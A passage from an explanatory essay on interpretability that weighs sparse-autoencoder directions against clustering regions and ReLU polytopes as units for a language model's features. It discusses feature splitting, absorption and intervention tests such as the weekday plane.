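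### Regions that the network creates

Another defence of regions is based on the mathematics of ReLU layers. A ReLU layer is piecewise linear, meaning its output is a linear function of its input as long as the same neurons stay active. The layer therefore divides its input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Engels and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal by Black and colleagues to interpret networks through these polytopes, and to treat areas with few boundaries as places where a linear representation could be valid.

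The three-neuron layer from the first section shows how this works. Neuron 1 is active when h₁ > 0, neuron 2 when h₂ > h₁, and neuron 3 when h₁ > h₂. Two lines, h₁ = 0 and h₁ = h₂, thus divide the plane into four wedges. In the wedge that contains (2, 1), neurons 1 and 3 are active and the output is always

$$(2h_1-2h_2,\ h_1).$$

Clusters generally don't follow these boundaries. The points (2, 1) and (20, 10) lie in the same wedge but far apart, so k-means could easily put them in different clusters. The points (2, 1.9) and (2, 2.1) lie in different wedges, but any reasonable clustering would group them. Grouping them is correct, because the layer's outputs for them, (0.2, 2) and (0.3, 2.3), are also close. A ReLU layer is continuous, so crossing one boundary does not by itself change the output much.

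Polytopes are also far too numerous to serve as units. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, each token has a pattern of which neurons are active, and nearly every token probably has its own pattern. Gated layers with smooth activation functions don't have exact polytopes. The polytope view shows that regions are a natural way to think about a network, but it doesn't support the particular regions that k-means or leader clustering returns. The layer is linear within each polytope, so directions remain useful there.

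The stable areas around the weekdays are a more promising kind of natural region. They depend on how all the later layers respond, and the model's output changes quickly between them. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know what causes these areas or whether low sensitivity reliably marks activations that occur in normal text.

### Directions have similar problems

Sparse autoencoders avoid the combination problem in principle, but the sparsity penalty used in training can bring it back. The clearest sign is feature splitting, where a larger autoencoder often has several more specific features in place of one feature in a smaller autoencoder. For example, Bricken and colleagues found many features for "the".

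The penalty alone can cause splitting, for the same reason that one unit could rebuild the activation (4, 4) at a lower penalty than two. If a feature has two dimensions and its activations point in many directions, a separate unit for each direction keeps the penalty low. Engels and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why an autoencoder is likely to learn many directions for a single two-dimensional feature. A larger dictionary has room for more of these directions, so the number of directions is weak evidence of the number of features.

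In their work on neuron groups, Shafran and colleagues argue instead that splitting reflects how the model builds specific features from shared neurons, and so need not be a by-product of training. Their intervention on the weekday neurons supports this for one family of concepts. Splitting would occur under either explanation, so observing it doesn't show which is right.

Absorption, in which a general unit stops firing on some of its examples, also follows from the penalty. Let one direction s stand for words that begin with S and a perpendicular direction n for the word "snake". The activation at "snake" is s + n, so the two coefficients add up to 2. If the autoencoder replaces n with a unit halfway between s and n, that unit alone can rebuild "snake" with a coefficient of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as accurate, because "snake" always begins with S and so n never occurs without s.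 But the unit for S no longer fires on "snake", so its label has an exception that a reader would not expect.

Hard clustering has an extreme version of the same problem. If "snake" has its own region, the region for other words with S contains no "snake" tokens, because each token belongs to only one region. An autoencoder can keep a general unit and a specific one active together, although its sparsity penalty discourages this.

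Directions and regions also both depend on the data and on the size of the autoencoder or mixture used to find them. When Shafran and colleagues increased the number of clusters in their Gemma mixtures from 1,000 to 32,000, many clusters shifted from broad topics to specific words. In Llama, most clusters stayed broad even at the largest size. Researchers also choose an autoencoder's size, and retraining it with another random seed changes many of its features.

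The long sums that autoencoders produce can also be hard to interpret. Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activations with each method and measured what share of the parts' total length came from parts that were interpretable in context. The share averaged 0.96 for the mixtures, which use one centre and one local offset, and 0.29 for public autoencoders. The comparison favours the mixtures in two ways. The centre probably includes the layer's shared offset, which makes it long, and the annotators judged the local offset by whether an activation resembled its neighbours, which is an easier test than matching a fixed description. Still, if most of the active parts in a decomposition have no clear connection to the text, it is hard to say that the decomposition explains the activation.

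### Does the model use the unit?

Researchers can mean two things by "feature". On a realist reading, the model has certain features whether or not anyone looks for them, and an extraction method can get them right or wrong. A feature on an instrumental reading is part of a useful description of the model. Two dictionaries that divide the same layer differently can then both be good, one for detecting topics and the other for editing facts, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

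The combination argument matters little on the instrumental reading if the task is detection. A region for French adjectives about red things may detect those adjectives well, even though it is a poor unit for changing the language of a sentence. The argument is serious on the realist reading, because there a region is a feature only if the rest of the model uses it as one.

To test that claim in the hypothetical layer with colours and languages, one could compute the shift from English to French using only tokens for red, then add it to English tokens for the other nine colours. If the model continues in French every time, later layers respond to language in the same way whatever the colour, and the 19 directions describe the model better than the 200 regions. If the shift works only for red, later layers respond to the specific combination of colour and language.

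To test the boundary between two neighbouring regions, one can move an activation in small equal steps from the mean of one to the mean of the other and record the output after each step. If the regions function as units in the model, the output should stay nearly the same at first, change quickly around the boundary and then settle again. A steady change would suggest that the boundary exists only in the clustering. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on the weekdays, starting from known categories. Nobody seems to have published one for regions that k-means or leader clustering found without labels.

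A realist claim gains further support when the unit also works on a task that was not used to find it. Engels and colleagues found a weekday plane by clustering autoencoder directions at layer 8 of Mistral, then used it to intervene on weekday arithmetic. At that layer, it worked nearly as well as a plane fitted to the arithmetic prompts. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still shifted the answers strongly towards the new day, while the plane fitted to the prompts at layer 8 had almost no effect. If the autoencoder's plane were only a convenient summary of its training data, there would be no particular reason to expect it to carry over.

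Even so, part of a description can be real even if the rest isn't. In a mixture of factor analysers, rotating the local directions within a cluster gives exactly the same model of the data, so the space they span may correspond to something in the network, but the individual directions can't. Similarly, different methods describe the days of the week as seven regions, a circle, or a shared group of neurons with smaller groups for each day. In all three descriptions, the models represent seven days that have a good deal in common, but the units are different. The experiments so far support the shared claim much better than any particular choice of units.
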